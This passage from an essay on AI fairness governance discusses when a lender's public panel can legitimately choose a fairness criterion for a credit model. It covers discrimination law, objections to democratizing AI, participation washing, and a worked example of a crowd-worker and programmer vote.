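Even a unanimous panel cannot give a lender permission to break the law. In the worked example, the lender restored predictive parity by applying a stricter rule to group B. If B were an ethnic group in the United States, this would probably violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and certain other traits.

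Such limits protect minorities from a majority's preferences, even when those preferences are sincere. Savulescu and colleagues cite a German government ethics commission that took this approach to driverless cars. In its report, the commission prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident, although people around the world tend to favour sparing the young.

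Discrimination law is less useful for choosing among the options it permits. Wong notes that algorithms can disadvantage people based on patterns that no law covers, and that legislation changes slowly. For instance, a lender might penalise applicants with no registered telephone without using any legally protected trait. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy documents on AI also offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness.

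A lender should have lawyers check the options before a panel sees them, and should tell the panel what the lawyers removed and why. If panel members think the law itself is unfair, their objection is useful evidence for legislators, even though the lender cannot act on it.

### Have elected institutions already decided?

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2023) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that these calls rest on weak grounds and are morally short-sighted, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that create new injustices, and be the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt the calls.

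The point about existing institutions is the most serious challenge to a lender's panel. Banks had the power to refuse loans long before they had machine learning, and elected legislatures already regulate that power. A hundred people chosen by the lender have no comparable mandate. And because the most disadvantaged people are the least able to take part, a panel may give more influence to people who already have plenty of it.

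Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. They argue that a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text does not mean voters have decided that companies may replace translators with AI. Similarly, a ban on discrimination does not settle how a lender should trade false positives against false negatives. Public bodies have similar gaps. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often introduced algorithms on their own authority rather than through political decisions. Binns adds that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, so requiring an organisation to justify a particular system supplements the law.

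To limit the burden on participants, Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying them and focusing their involvement on governing a system rather than designing it, since design work takes more effort and may mainly benefit the developer. They accept that there may be better ways to prevent discriminatory results, but maintain that people should have a say for its own sake. In the wider dispute over democratizing AI, *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common arguments against it as misconceptions.

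Himmelreich's objection succeeds against a panel that claims to override a legislature. It is much weaker when the legislature has left the choice to the lender, because without a panel the lender would choose alone.

### Consultation for show

An organisation can also consult people after it has made a decision, to make that decision look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation washing". They point out that people already take part in machine learning on a huge scale, for example when crowd workers label the images that train a model. These workers contribute labour but have almost no power over how companies use it, so the fact that people "participated" is little evidence that they had a say.

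Consultation can become a performance even when nobody intends it. Sloane and colleagues describe cities that require public workshops before they approve a building project, though experts may then ignore what people said. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) draws on earlier studies to conclude that most participatory AI efforts also become performances. Organisers usually ask people about details, often after someone else has made the main decisions. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, could object to Smart Check but could not stop the trial.

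The remedy is to make consultation honest, since abandoning it would leave all the power with the organisation. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to ask for consent, pay people for their work, and design each consultation for its setting. They reserve the language of justice for genuine, long-term partnerships. A lender could also write down in advance which decisions remain open and which answers would change its plans. If no answer would change them, the lender should call the exercise market research.

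### Evidence, advice, veto or decision

Whether a panel is good enough depends on how the organisation wants to use its answer. The table adapts Wong's conditions to four possible roles.

| Role | Who must be on the panel | Reasons | Authorisation | Challenge and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about values | A sample that supports the claim made from it | Helpful for interpreting answers | Participants' informed consent | Others can inspect the questions and data |
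| Advice | People with the full range of relevant experience | The panel explains its advice and the organisation replies | An invitation with a clear remit | The panel can respond to the reply and return to the issue |
| Veto | People who can speak for the group that the veto protects | The panel states what harm or wrong it wants to prevent | A rule, fixed in advance, that says what it can block and what happens then | The organisation can revise its proposal, and an independent body hears disputes |
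| Binding decision | Fair representation of everyone subject to the decision | Public reasons that people who disagree could accept | Law, or a mandate from the people bound | Appeals, scheduled review and outside enforcement |

A panel used as evidence needs to represent only the people it is meant to describe. To claim that 60% of applicants favour a criterion, a lender needs a representative sample of applicants. If it only wants to learn what kinds of objection exist, it can interview 20 varied people without estimating percentages.

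The value of a panel's advice depends more on the quality of its reasons than on how representative the panel is. A panel with too many graduates can still make an argument that the lender ought to answer, but a panel without any refused applicants will probably miss something. The lender still makes the final decision and is therefore responsible for it.

A veto gives the panel real power, so granting one requires a good reason. The strongest reason is that the group faces a serious harm that others might overlook. A veto needs less justification than a binding decision because it cannot impose a new rule on anyone else, but this holds only if the default is tolerable.

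A panel needs authority to make a binding decision, and even a perfect random sample does not provide it. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may more readily accept representatives they elect, while a lottery may produce representatives who resemble them more closely. But resembling people does not give a panel the right to decide for them. A court jury can bind a defendant because the law gives it that power and provides for appeals. A lender's panel would need a comparable source of authority, such as a statute or an agreement with an organisation that applicants had chosen to represent them.

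Every role that affects real decisions needs a way to correct mistakes. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public's ability to contest decisions collectively helps guard against erroneous, exclusionary and arbitrary ones. This matters especially for fairness criteria, because people may not learn how a criterion affects them until a lender has used it for a year.

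### A hundred crowd workers and ten programmers

Suppose a firm that sells credit models asks 100 crowd workers and ten of its own programmers to choose between equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity. Equalized odds gets 62 votes from the crowd workers and eight from the programmers, or 64% of the total. The firm adopts it and tells banks that the model reflects "what people consider fair".

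The vote is evidence only that most of these 110 people preferred equalized odds to two alternatives. The crowd workers' 62% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way even if they were a random sample of applicants, and they were only a convenience sample. Combining the two groups makes the result harder to interpret, because the programmers' 9% share of the vote reflects only how many of them the firm happened to ask. The firm could still use the exercise to learn whether its explanations made sense and which considerations it had missed.

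The panel could also give useful advice if the firm asked for reasons. Programmers can explain that equalized odds may require data on applicants' ethnicity, or that a criterion is hard to maintain as the economy changes. Crowd workers who have been refused credit may have relevant experience, but the firm did not ask about it. Nobody was on the panel to represent rejected applicants, so the firm would need to recruit some before it could say it had consulted the people affected.

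Neither group has a good claim to a veto on behalf of applicants. But a single programmer who notices that the model breaks discrimination law should be able to halt its release, even if the other nine disagree, because that power would come from the law and the programmer's professional duty.

The vote does not justify a binding decision, because the panel did not represent applicants or give them reasons, nobody authorised it to decide for them, and they cannot appeal. The firm also chose the voters, the three options and the majority rule, so it cannot pass responsibility for the result to the panel.

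Equalized odds might still be the right choice. The firm could argue that people who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and that people who would default should face the same risk of wrongly receiving one. It would also have to disclose that approvals may be less reliable for one group than for another, as they were in the worked example. A rejected applicant, a bank or a regulator could examine and dispute that argument, and the vote of 70 to 40 adds very little to it.
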